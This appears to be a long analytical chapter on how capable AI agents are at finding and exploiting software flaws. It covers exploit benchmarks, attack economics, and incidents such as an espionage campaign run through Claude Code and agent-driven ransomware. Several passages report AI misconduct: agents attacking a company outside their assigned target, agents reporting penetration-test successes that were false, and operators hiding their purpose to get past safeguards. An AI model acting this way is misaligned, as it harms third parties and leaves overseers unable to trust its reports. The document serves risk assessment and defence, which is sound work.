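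Anthropic's own test used a set of flaws in the JavaScript engine of Firefox 147. SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Autonomously Discovers, Exploits Zero-Days* reports that Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced one 181 times and got partway on 29 more. The 181 is a count of successful attempts, not different flaws, so it shows that Mythos Preview was far more reliable than Opus 4.6 but not how many kinds of flaw it could exploit.

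In a broader internal test, Anthropic had each model look for flaws on its own. It ran each model once on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst result on a five-grade scale, from a simple crash to complete control of what the program does next. Opus 4.6 produced a few hundred crashes, and only one of them got as high as the third grade. Mythos Preview reached the top grade on ten fully patched targets. Ten in 7,000 is a low rate, but an operator can repeat the search as many times as they like.

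Two academic tests from May 2026 are more exact. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) used 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine inside Chrome, with all of its normal defences on. The agent got the source code, the patch that fixed the flaw, and 300 turns, each with one round of thinking and one use of a tool. A program verified which of 16 separate achievements the agent reached, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses.

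The eight publicly available models routinely reached the faulty code and often crashed the engine. Only one of them, GPT-5.5, managed to run its own code, on one flaw and only with OpenAI's own coding tool as the scaffold. Mythos Preview did so on 18 of the 41 flaws. Anthropic ran the trials of its own models, and Lee and Brumley verified the results. Cheng and colleagues count 21 when they include a second set of trials, in which the test software prompted the model to use up its turns or to wrap up in time.

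The second test, *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), has 898 known flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. For each flaw, the agent received the source code, a description and an input that triggered the flaw, but not the patch, and had one two-hour attempt. For the main results, Wang and colleagues switched off the target's standard defences and used special access programs that removed the AI companies' filters. They then reran every solved task with the defences on.

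| Model | Exploited the intended flaw | Got in by any route | Exploited the intended flaw with standard defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 226 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 210 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 65 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 36 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 18 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 11 | 0 |

With the defences on, the best model's success rate falls from about 17% of the 898 flaws to 5%, which is a good argument for ordinary defences. But an unknown number of the flaws may not be exploitable at all, so the success rate on exploitable flaws may be higher than 5%. The agents also often got in through a flaw that nobody had pointed out to them. Sometimes they found a more useful flaw near the intended one, and in a few cases they gave up on the intended flaw and looked for others. An agent being tested on exploitation may therefore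 also be doing discovery.

Extra time helped only some models. When Wang and colleagues extended the limit to six hours, Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after two hours. The newer Opus 4.7 did worse than Opus 4.6, often because it classified a flaw as not exploitable early on and stopped.

The ExploitGym results come from models with their filters turned off. When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's default filters back on for GPT-5.5, the filters blocked every attempt, usually before the model had used any tools. So the figure of 120 applies only to approved testers and anyone who gets past the filters.

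With defences on, Mythos Preview exploited 18 of 41 V8 flaws in ExploitBench (44%) and 17 of 185 in ExploitGym (9%). Most of the gap probably comes from how the tests were set up. The ExploitBench agents saw the patch, which shows where the mistake was, and had three trials instead of one. ExploitBench also used flaws for which Google offers a $10,000 reward to the first person with a working exploit, while ExploitGym includes crashes from automatic testing, many of which may be impossible to exploit. The 44% figure is therefore the better guide to how often such an agent can exploit a serious browser flaw after the maker patches it, while 9% is better for a browser bug picked at random.

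ExploitBench didn't stay difficult for long. On September 1st, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported a perfect score for Astra. The flaws it tests and their fixes had been public for some time, and the model might have learned answers in training, so OpenAI built a second set from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August. Astra far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on these too, and it found and used two zero-days that weren't part of the test. Astra achieved these results with the level of access that OpenAI gives approved defenders, not in the version ordinary customers use.

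OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the "Critical" level in the company's safety rules. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes this level as the ability, with the right tools and access, to find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In expert-led assessments, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer behind it. It also went from an ordinary account to full control of a hardened operating system.

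Irregular gives a more cautious account, in which the model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". In Irregular's test, Astra exploited the browser engine with the browser's sandbox, which confines a web page's code, turned off. The two accounts don't necessarily conflict, because the targets and the effort may have differed. OpenAI's account is better evidence that such attacks are possible, since one success is enough to show that, but Irregular's may be better evidence of how often they work. Experts led OpenAI's assessments, so some of the success may have been due to them rather than the model.

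Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 reports that the model equals or beats Mythos 5 across the company's internal cyber tests and does substantially better than Claude Opus 5 on ExploitBench, ExploitGym and the Firefox test. Claude Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have come out since, so the best current models would probably score higher than the figures here.

Cheng and colleagues tested discovery and exploitation together on 12 smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. Thieves had robbed all 12 after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have remembered the answers. Each model had eight tries to find the flaw and steal the money in a simulation. Mythos Preview was the only model to succeed on all 12, which were worth $35 million. But smart contracts are a favourable case for an agent, since the code is usually short and success is easy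 to recognise.

### Completing an intrusion

A working exploit often gives an attacker only one machine out of hundreds. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests how far models can get beyond that point by using a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. Its range "The Last Ones" imitates a company network that takes an attacker 32 steps to control fully, starting from a first look around. The institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them.

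In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a later version of Mythos Preview finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. The later version also finished a second range, "Cooling Tower", a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had got stuck in that range's ordinary office computers.

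Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write, and the agents were still making progress at that limit. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 also made steadily more progress each time their computing power was multiplied, with no sign of levelling off. An agent that fails on the range may therefore only have needed more computing power.

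The ranges are easier to attack than real companies in some important ways: the agent starts with network access, nobody is defending the network, and the agent is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it network access. AISI said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

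There is less evidence about defended networks. In September 2026 the consulting firm Booz Allen tested whether several models could find flaws in software without the source code, and whether they could attack a defended company network, from first access to full administrator control. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* reports that only Claude Mythos gained full administrator control. Booz Allen based its scores on traffic records, security logs and intrusion sensors rather than the models' own output about their success, which makes the result more trustworthy than most.

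Irregular's tests of long attack scenarios show a similar rise. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 59% of attempts, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and solved 9 of the 10 scenarios at least once. But on separate tasks that measured how well a model avoids detection, the two scored almost the same, at 52% and 51%. If that holds more widely, active defenders may be a larger obstacle than the range scores suggest, because models have been improving faster at completing undefended ranges than at staying unnoticed.

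AISI also measures progress by the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, counted in the hours a human expert would need. In February 2026 the institute estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months, compared with its November 2025 estimate of every eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend. It is hard to say by how much, because the suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. The tasks are also separate puzzles rather than campaigns against a network, so the trend can't be used to forecast when an agent will defeat a company's defenses.

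### What a person still does

At the end of 2025, people still did most of the thinking in a long attack. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* described models that wrote correct commands but lost track of the network, forgot what they had already tried and failed to recover from dead ends. People had to set the goals, coordinate the work and correct the mistakes. Irregular did not call these limits permanent, and within about half a year the range results had made much of its description out of date.

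In most of the 2026 tests, a person still chose the target, told the agent to attack and gave it whatever access it needed. None of that requires much skill. A person who can't write an exploit can still name a company. (Agents don't always keep to the target they are given. During one run of ExploitGym, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems.)

Checking the results takes more skill, and here agents are still unreliable. *From Assistant to Agent* (November 2026) examined 360 runs of AI systems for penetration testing. The systems reported success 132 times, and a manual check confirmed 69 of these. Some had guessed the answer, and others had treated an unsupported observation as proof. A penetration tester who passed on these reports would mislead the client about half the time. A criminal may mind less, because he loses little from a false success and can easily recognise stolen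 data. Any study that counts the successes its agents report without checking what they did probably overstates their ability.

The scaffold is also human work, and it seems to matter less than it used to. *Baselines Before Architecture* (2026) compares specialised attack scaffolds with Codex CLI, OpenAI's general coding tool, on 104 web-hacking tasks. With GPT-5, the plain tool solved 70 tasks in each of two passes and 81 different tasks across both. MAPTA, a specialised scaffold, had a reported score of 77% with the same model, about ten percentage points above the plain tool's single-pass average. With GPT-5.5 and the same scaffold, the plain tool solved 96 tasks in each pass and 99 across both.

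Happe and colleagues worried about this situation, in which somebody connects a stronger model to old code. The result also suggests that withholding a specialised scaffold protects less than it appears to, at least on tasks like these, because a better general model soon does as well without one. Specialised scaffolds may still be cheaper to run, and they may matter more in long intrusions, which the 104 tasks don't test.

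### The ability that matters most for publishing attacks

Of the four abilities, exploit development matters most to whether researchers should publish their attacks. For difficult flaws, Rescorla's P, the loss to people who patch late, has been tolerable partly because few people could turn a patch or a short description into a working exploit, and those who could needed time. ExploitBench gives an agent nearly the same task, providing the old program and the patch. In May 2026 the public models almost never produced a working exploit, but in September one of OpenAI's models did so for every flaw in the set.

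The ability to find new flaws has a more mixed effect. It raises r, the chance that an attacker will find the same flaw, and so strengthens the case for telling the maker. An agent that only runs existing exploits changes less, because Metasploit has offered those for years, though the agent helps people who wouldn't have known which exploit to pick. The ability to complete an intrusion makes every successful break-in worse, however the attacker learned of the flaw, so it increases the harm from staying silent as well as the harm from publishing.

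An agent's ability to develop exploits will also matter more for some flaws than for others. The booking flaw never needed a skilled exploit writer, so anyone who read the announcement could already have used it, and an agent only makes the attack quicker to repeat. The risk from browser and operating-system flaws changes much more, because late patchers were protected mainly by the skill an attack required. Many ordinary bugs lie in between. In ExploitGym the best model exploited only 5% of the flaws with the usual defences on, so in the spring of 2026 agents still couldn't turn most bug reports into working attacks. Later models have narrowed that margin of safety, so a researcher who relies on it should test the particular flaw with a current model.

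One can reasonably argue that finding flaws matters more than writing exploits. The usual defence of attack research assumes that makers fix the flaws reported to them privately. If 530 serious reports had led to only 75 patches, private reporting no longer reliably gets flaws fixed, which is a problem for anyone who runs a search agent on other people's software. But how much harm the other 455 flaws can do before they are patched depends mainly on how many attackers can write exploits for them.

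## When attacks become cheap

An attacker who can write an exploit still has to decide whether the attack is worth the money, and attackers ignore most flaws. Only about 1% of the vulnerabilities published in 2025 were confirmed to have been attacked by the end of that year, according to figures from the security company VulnCheck cited in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026). An agent that makes attacks cheaper could therefore do a lot of damage without matching an expert's skill, because some of the attacks that nobody bothered with would become profitable. Carlini (2025), in *Are large language models worth it?*, argues that language models could cause harm at scale even if they never become much better than the best people at any one kind of attack.

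### How many victims an attacker needs

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, use a simple model of an attacker who only wants money:

value of an attack = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit

A program can become worth attacking without becoming less secure if exploits get cheaper. Suppose an attacker makes $20 from each victim (the numbers here are invented). An exploit that costs $50,000 needs 2,500 victims to break even, and one that costs $2,000 needs 100. Five hundred clinics use the booking program, so an attacker could take in $10,000 from it. The attacker would lose $40,000 with the expensive exploit and make $8,000 with the cheap one.

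Attackers have mostly gone after popular software because it gives them more potential victims for their effort. An exploit for a program with ten thousand users takes less work than one for a program with ten million, but nowhere near a thousand times less, since somebody has to work out how the program functions in either case. Honest researchers also neglect little-used programs, because they get less recognition for the work and small software makers rarely pay rewards. As a result, these programs probably have many easy-to-find flaws that nobody has looked for.

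Carlini and colleagues tested this on 200 Chrome extensions, each with fewer than a thousand users. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported flaws in 54 of them. The researchers checked these by hand and found that 19 were real, three of them serious. Running the model cost $270. They wrote to the developers, one of whom replied and fixed the extension.

In May 2025 they thought such attacks were still too expensive to be profitable. They pointed out that companies with millions of users paid an average reward of only $501 for the same type of flaw. But $270 for three serious flaws is $90 each, or 9 cents per user for an extension with a thousand users, which doesn't sound prohibitive. The $270 excludes what were probably the larger costs, checking 54 reports by hand and writing the exploits, which the models of the time could not do.

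Models can now do much more of that work. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Mythos Preview 21 recently patched flaws in Windows. It built working exploits for eight of them for a total of $15,700 in usage fees, or about $2,000 each, the same as the cheap exploit in the example. These exploits give an attacker full control of a machine, but only if the attacker can already run programs on it.

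They also fall well short of the most expensive exploits on the market. In 2024 one broker offered $5 million to $7 million for a way into an iPhone. Pesoli and colleagues stress that buyers at that level pay for reliability, exclusive use and a low risk of detection, and that a $2,000 test result guarantees none of these.

### Treating each victim differently

The other way to make an attack profitable is to get more from each victim. Ransomware attacks every victim the same way, by encrypting their files and demanding money to unlock them. Some victims have backups and won't pay. Many of them probably have something on the machine that they would pay more to protect, but a criminal with a million victims can't read all their mail to find it. Attackers have therefore had to choose between crude attacks on many people and careful attacks on a few.

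A language model can search emails for passwords. Carlini and colleagues tried this on half a million emails from about 150 Enron employees, made public after the company collapsed. Models found over 600 passwords, and more than 95% of what they flagged was correct. A conventional scanning tool found about half as many, and just under 70% of what it flagged was correct. But the conventional tool cost $1.50 to run, while the cheapest suitable models cost $60 to $100.

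In a second experiment, a stronger model read each employee's correspondence as a whole and correctly inferred that one man was having an affair with a colleague. Reading everyone's mail this way would have cost several thousand dollars, which is a lot for one secret, though the mail may have contained others. The researchers had some grounds for expecting prices to fall, since GPT-4o mini was better at finding passwords than the original GPT-4 and cost less than a hundredth as much.

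If tailoring raises the profit per victim from $20 to $100 after the cost of the reading, the $50,000 exploit breaks even at 500 victims instead of 2,500. The $2,000 exploit would break even at 20.

The formula assumes that the profit per victim doesn't depend on how many other attackers are doing the same thing. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, studied discussions on cybercrime forums and found romance scammers complaining that AI had made their potential victims warier and the market more crowded. AI could have the same effect on tailored fraud. Profits from blackmail may fall less, because a real secret is still worth hiding when other people are being blackmailed too.

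### Thirty tries

Agents fail often, but an attacker can tolerate this if failed attempts cost little and successes are easy to recognise. For example, a program can check whether an exploit meant to read a protected file has produced the file's contents, and restart the agent if it hasn't. For this reason, Carlini considers the best of thirty tries an entirely fair measure of an agent's ability to find flaws.

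As in Kletnieks's calculation, independent tries add up quickly. At 5% a try, the chance that at least one of thirty succeeds is

1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.79, or 79%.

The real figure is much lower. In tests that Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) describes, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found previously unknown flaws in 5% of software projects on a single try, and in a little over 33% when it had thirty tries at each. (Thirty tries at a related task, reproducing a known flaw, cost about $45.)

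The tries weren't independent because the projects differed. Suppose the model has a 15% chance per try on a third of the projects and no chance on the rest, for an average of 5%. After thirty tries it will have succeeded on nearly all of the first group and none of the second, or about 33% of all the projects. The true pattern is surely less neat, but Xiao, Abbott and colleagues saw something similar when they ran Mythos Preview fifty times on each of 18 Firefox flaws. It triggered seven of them on all fifty tries, and success depended much more on the flaw than on luck.

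An attacker with no particular target can therefore find more flaws by trying new projects than by retrying old ones. At Anthropic's success rates, 3,000 tries spread over 100 projects would find flaws in about 33 of them, while one try at each of 3,000 similar projects would find flaws in about 150. The 79% figure overstates the danger to any one project, but people with ordinary software are still at risk because a cheap agent can try all of it.

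Xiao, Killian and colleagues measured both sides of the price formula in one experiment on smart contracts. In October 2025 they ran a GPT-5 agent once on each of 2,849 contracts with no known flaws, at an average cost of $1.22 per run and a total of $3,476. The agent found two flaws and exploited them in a simulation for $3,694. It failed in more than 99.9% of runs but made an average net profit of $109 per exploit.

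That profit is very small, and it leaves out the wages of the people who built the agent. But nearly all the spending went on contracts that yielded nothing, so an attacker who chose targets better would make more. The number of tokens that Claude models needed for a successful exploit also fell by about two-thirds in roughly six months. A real thief used one of the two flaws to take about $1,000 four days after the agent had found it. This is only one case, but it fits the suspicion that attackers will soon rediscover flaws that agents find easily.

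Cheap repetition helps with only some parts of an attack. Sean Heelan's *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* separates problems that an agent can solve on the attacker's own computers from those it must solve inside the victim's network. An agent working on the attacker's computers can fail a thousand times at writing an exploit without the defenders noticing. In the victim's network, one wrong step may alert them, and they can then throw the attacker out and close the way in.

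*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) makes the stronger claim that failures don't meaningfully limit attackers who can make attempts on a massive scale. That seems right for searching through code and for attacking thousands of unrelated victims, but wrong for attacking one particular hospital whose staff have just noticed the first attempt.

### Attacker scarcity

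Many organisations are safe mainly because the people who could break in are busy with other targets. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* uses the term "attacker scarcity" for the assumption that few targets ever face an expert attack, because such attacks need rare skills and a lot of time. Its example is a software company with fifty employees, which has little to fear from experts even if its defences are poor, because anyone capable of an expert attack has more valuable targets.

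If models supply the expertise, the company loses that protection. Irregular thinks this can happen even if no agent can carry out a whole attack alone. A criminal who still directs the operation can attack more targets if they no longer have to wait for a specialist at the hardest steps.

Heelan reached a similar conclusion by experiment. He gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a small JavaScript engine, and asked for exploits under various restrictions. The agents wrote more than forty, mostly in under an hour each. A run with Opus 4.5 cost about $30, and the hardest task, which GPT-5.2 solved, cost about $150 including parallel runs. As the tasks got harder he could keep buying more attempts, and he ran out of budget before he reached the limit of what the models could do. He thinks people should prepare for a time when a group's attacks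 are limited by the number of tokens it can buy rather than the number of hackers it employs. Heelan notes that QuickJS is at least ten times smaller than the engines in Chrome and Firefox, so these costs don't apply to those browsers. The essay *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* goes further and puts the new price of "elite attention" at epsilon, meaning close to zero.

Irregular sells security testing, so it benefits when companies worry about AI attacks. The evidence in its essay is mostly rising scores on its own tests, with one expert-level cryptography task as an example. The scores suggest that models are improving, but they don't show that small companies are facing more expert attacks. Still, the basic idea follows from the price formula, so a reader can accept it without relying on Irregular's word.

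It is less certain that attackers gain more than defenders, as Irregular also claims. Irregular reasons that attackers can pick the weakest point while defenders must protect every point. But once an attacker is inside a monitored network, the advantage partly reverses, because the defender needs only one alarm to go off.

### What else an attack costs

An exploit is often a small part of a criminal's budget. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) gives rough estimates of a ransomware group's costs: about $100,000 a month for a team of ten, perhaps 20% of each ransom for the supplier of the ransomware, and $10,000 to $50,000 for an exploit if the group buys one. Staff would then cost the group $1.2 million a year. Paying $2,000 instead of $50,000 for one exploit would save it $48,000, or 4% of that staff cost.

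Fixed costs like these make the earlier example much weaker. If running the campaign costs another $30,000 and each victim brings in $20, the attacker with the $50,000 exploit needs 4,000 victims to break even, and the one with the $2,000 exploit needs 1,600. A 96% drop in the cost of the exploit reduces the number of victims needed by only 60%. An attack on the five hundred clinics would lose money with either exploit.

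Hughes and colleagues provide the best evidence that these other obstacles matter in practice. They studied more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels, spanning over fifteen years. In their account, the harder problems for most cybercrime businesses are administration, dealing with customers, and turning the proceeds into usable money while police and infrastructure companies try to prevent it. Most are not held back by a lack of technical skill, since beginners can already get ready-made tools and mostly preferred them to writing their own with AI. The researchers found no market on these forums for AI services that would take over cashing out or running servers. From January 2026, forum members widely adopted Claude for ordinary programming, and many then complained that they couldn't make money from what they had built.

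These findings count against any forecast that cheap exploits will quickly produce a matching number of crimes. They are weaker evidence about professional gangs and governments, which the study deliberately left out and which are less likely to discuss their methods on open forums. The main analysis also stops in January 2026, before Mythos Preview. Some of the dull work may get easier too, since the researchers found forum members using agents for administrative chores. The risk of arrest probably won't fall in the same way, because an attack that makes $20 a victim needs many victims, and each of them may go to the police.

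Pesoli and colleagues argue that attackers take the cheapest reliable path to what they want, which is often a stolen password or a deceptive email. In Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches, 20% of breaches began with an exploited vulnerability, 22% with stolen or abused log-in details and 16% with phishing. An attacker who can buy a receptionist's password for $50 has little reason to spend $2,000 on an exploit to get into the same clinic. Cheaper exploits therefore change little until they cost less than the alternatives, and they matter most for targets where the alternatives don't work.

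### Defenders' costs

Software makers can run the same searches as attackers at the same prices. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. The run that found the most serious flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it, so the fair price is that of the whole search. Pesoli and colleagues calculate that if "several dozen" means 24 to 48, each finding cost at most $417 to $833 on average.

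The Anthropic team expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in the end, but only after a difficult period. Fuzzers also worried people at first, and they ended up helping defenders more.

Defenders have to pay for checking and fixing flaws as well as finding them. When Claude Opus 4.6 searched Firefox, Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports, of which 22 were security vulnerabilities. Pesoli and colleagues estimate that checking all 112 would cost $5,600 to $56,000 if an expert paid $100 to $250 an hour spent half an hour to two hours on each. That is $255 to $2,545 per real vulnerability, not including the cost of writing, testing and shipping a fix. An attacker also has to check results, but can stop at the first flaw that works and doesn't have to repair anything.

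Mozilla can pay people to do this, but many open-source projects depend on volunteers working in their evenings, and the developers of small browser extensions may not do it at all. So cheaper searching probably helps defenders most with popular software and least with the little-used programs that have only now become worth attacking.

This changes the case for publishing flaws in those programs. When nobody bothered to search them, Rescorla's formula usually favoured keeping flaws secret. Agents that are cheap to run make secrecy riskier, but telling the developer achieves little if the developer never answers. A researcher who finds a serious flaw in an abandoned extension may have to ask the store distributing it to take it down.

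## People who direct agents to attack

Deliberate harm takes someone who is both able and willing to break in, and the people who are able are often not the ones who are willing. Most programmers who could have copied the dental patients' records would never have done so, and most people who would have sold the records didn't know how to get them. An agent could give the would-be sellers that ability without making anybody more willing to do harm.

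### Able and willing

Carlini makes this argument about biological weapons. From what he has heard, a specialist in biology could probably already make a virus that causes a pandemic. Society relies on people learning why they shouldn't do this during the long training it takes to learn how. If a model supplied the skill without that training, anyone who wanted to cause harm could use it.

He doesn't extend the argument to hacking and is generally reluctant to think about software this way. He points out that people use debuggers to write exploits, and nobody blames the debugger. He would never restrict hammers or debuggers, but he supports rules against enriching uranium in a garage, even though uranium is in some sense also just a tool. In November 2025 language models still felt like tools to him, but he thought it would be irresponsible to promise never to class them with weapons.

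Happe and colleagues apply a similar argument to hacking, and call the problem a "capability-ethics gap". Professional testers used to spend years learning in courses and on the job, and they absorbed the profession's ethics along with its techniques. Somebody who asks a model to write an attack tool skips this training. They also can't judge whether the tool does what they meant it to, so they may cause unintended damage in addition to the damage they intended.

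Most of this argument holds even if training does little to teach hackers restraint, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that 1,000 people in a population of a million could break into a company, and that 1% of people are willing to, whatever their skill. Ten people are then both able and willing. If a model makes everybody able, the number rises to 10,000, though nobody has become more willing. Now suppose that training does teach restraint, so that only 0.1% of the skilled people are willing. The number of attackers then rises from one to nearly 10,000. The spread of ability multiplies it by a thousand, and it grows by another factor of ten because the new attackers never had the training that teaches restraint.

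### Criminals who already had the skill

The example exaggerates the danger because it starts with hardly any attackers. That may be about right for pandemic viruses, but criminal gangs and intelligence services have had skilled hackers for decades. Happe and colleagues leave malicious hackers out of their ethical analysis because they already work outside the profession's ethics and follow their own codes. Skill and restraint were probably never as closely linked in hacking as Carlini supposes they are in biology, if only because a teenager can learn to hack at home without the kind of laboratory that virology requires.

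People who were willing to attack but lacked skill could already do so without language models. The forum members that Hughes and colleagues studied could get ready-made tools, and most of them had trouble making money for reasons other than a lack of tools.

For hacking, then, it helps to split the harm into three parts:

harm = number of people able and willing × attacks per person × damage per attack

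A model can increase the number of attackers by bringing in newcomers, or the number of attacks per attacker by letting the same criminals attack more often. A gang that can attack five times as many companies does as much damage as five gangs did before, but the remedies differ. Refusals and account checks might stop a newcomer who depends on a commercial chatbot, but an intelligence service can avoid them by running an open-weight model on its own machines.

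Developers often make an agent ask a person for approval before it does something risky. Happe and colleagues point out that this prevents only accidents, because a person who wants to attack somebody will approve the attack.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

The first well-known case involved people who almost certainly had the skill already. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to spy on about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). MITRE, an American research organisation that catalogues attackers and their methods, describes the group more cautiously as having a "likely China nexus".

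Human operators chose the targets and hid the purpose of the work from Claude. Claude searched for weaknesses, wrote exploits and sorted through stolen data. The operators intervened at a few points, for example to approve the move from searching to attacking and to decide which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and an operator for two to ten minutes. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work by itself.

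Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful break-ins. The attackers took data from some of the victims and seem to have passed their access on to other teams. Anthropic names no victims and doesn't estimate what the thefts cost them.

There are several reasons to be careful with this account. The first is that Anthropic inferred the percentage from the number and speed of the requests and from patterns of activity. An agent can make thousands of requests while a person makes one decision, so the agent's share of the work will look large by this measure even if the person's decision mattered more. The figure is good evidence that the operators did little typing. Anthropic could also see only what the group did with Claude, so any work the operators did by hand or with other tools would lower the model's share of the whole campaign.

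Outsiders can't check much of it either. The report doesn't include the technical traces, such as network addresses, that would let other companies look for the same group on their own systems. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in its conclusion that defenders should use AI too. But it was also admitting that spies had got past its safeguards, which a company would be unlikely to invent. The general outline seems believable, but the percentage seems much less reliable.

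Claude also reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic considered this unreliability an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The company warned that less experienced groups might now be able to carry out attacks on this scale, but this was a forecast. The group in this case was well funded and had built its own scaffold, mostly to connect Claude to ordinary open-source penetration-testing tools. The group was already able and willing to carry out attacks, and Claude let it work on many targets at once.

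### JadePuffer

The next milestone was a much cruder attack in late June 2026, when an agent broke into a database server and destroyed much of what it found. The security company Sysdig recorded the attack and named the attacker JadePuffer. In *JADEPUFFER*, Clark (2026) assesses the attack as the first documented ransomware operation that a language model drove from start to finish.

Clark, who directs threat research at Sysdig, had good evidence that a model was at work. The attacker ran more than 600 separate pieces of code, full of comments explaining what each was for. Models write such comments by habit, and people seldom bother in code they will use once. After one failed log-in, the attacker diagnosed the problem and fixed it within 31 seconds. It also reacted to planted text in a way that made sense only if it had understood the words. (The planted text suggests that the first machine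 it entered was a decoy, which would explain how Sysdig could record so much.)

The agent encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and left a ransom note. It then deleted whole databases. It had never saved the encryption key, so the victim couldn't have recovered the records by paying.

The Bitcoin address in the note appears as an example throughout Bitcoin's documentation, but it is also a working wallet that somebody empties after every deposit. Clark couldn't tell whether the criminal used that wallet or the model reproduced the address from its training data, in which case any payment from the victim would have gone to a stranger.

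An experienced ransomware gang has a reason to keep its victims' data recoverable, because victims stop paying if payment doesn't get their data back. A person who leaves everything to an agent may not notice that it has discarded the key needed to recover the data. If JadePuffer's operator was a novice, this is the kind of unintended damage that Happe and colleagues worry about.

Nobody knows whether the operator was a novice, though. Clark told CyberScoop, in *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*, that a person had chosen the victim and set up the servers behind the attack. The agent also had an administrator's password for the database. It hadn't found the password during the attack, which suggests that somebody had got it in an earlier break-in. Early coverage went further than the evidence, with *AI agent ran a full ransomware attack solo, Sysdig says* (Constantin,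 2026) describing an attack with no human directing it.

Clark concludes that anyone who can afford to run an agent can now run ransomware. That seems too strong a conclusion to draw from one case, in which the operator's skill is unknown and somebody had already obtained the most useful password. Showing it would take several attacks by people with no criminal past and no stolen passwords.

Sysdig had seen no other victims when Clark spoke to CyberScoop. Later in July, *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models* (Mascellino, 2026) reported a follow-up campaign whose ransomware was built to destroy AI model files. Heath Renfrow of Fenix24, a company that helps victims recover, gave a calmer assessment in *Researchers Claim First Fully Agentic Ransomware* (Muncaster, 2026). He said that agents leave defenders less time, but that victims suffer the same losses whether or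 not an agent carries out the attack, and that companies should keep working on basics such as fast patching.

### Schools and multi-agent frameworks

Attacks in the following months combined human and machine work, and it is hard to tell which did what. In September a criminal using the 3AM ransomware broke into a group of schools in Britain and reached other schools from there. Baciu investigated the attack for the security company Bitdefender in *3AM Hits European Schools* and thinks that a person chose each task while a model dealt with the errors.

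His best evidence is the timing of the commands. After each of nine failed commands, the next attempt came 40 to 101 seconds later, whether the attacker had changed one detail or rewritten the whole command. A person would normally take longer to rewrite a command than to change one detail. Moving to a new task took minutes, about as long as somebody would need to read the results and decide what to do. Nine retries is a small sample. Bitdefender also never got access to the attacker's computer, so it couldn't identify the model or rule out a person copying text between a chatbot and the school's network.

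Apart from the ransomware, the attacker used tools that come with Windows and a few public ones. Baciu found nothing new in the toolkit, and to him the lesson of the case is that the attack worked anyway.

Attackers have also used tools that others made freely available. Happe and colleagues mention an attack in which somebody used an open-source scaffold to autonomously hack Thailand's Ministry of Finance.

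Google's threat researchers wrote on November 16th, in *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), that attackers were increasingly moving from simple prompts to multi-agent frameworks, which divide an attack among several agents. Arghire (2026) reports in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* that both state-backed groups and criminals were adopting these frameworks to speed up intrusions with many stages. Shaw (2026), relying on the news site 404 Media, reports in *Google Threat Intelligence Group spots 404 Media abuse of agentic tools* that the attackers were abusing frameworks meant for penetration testing.

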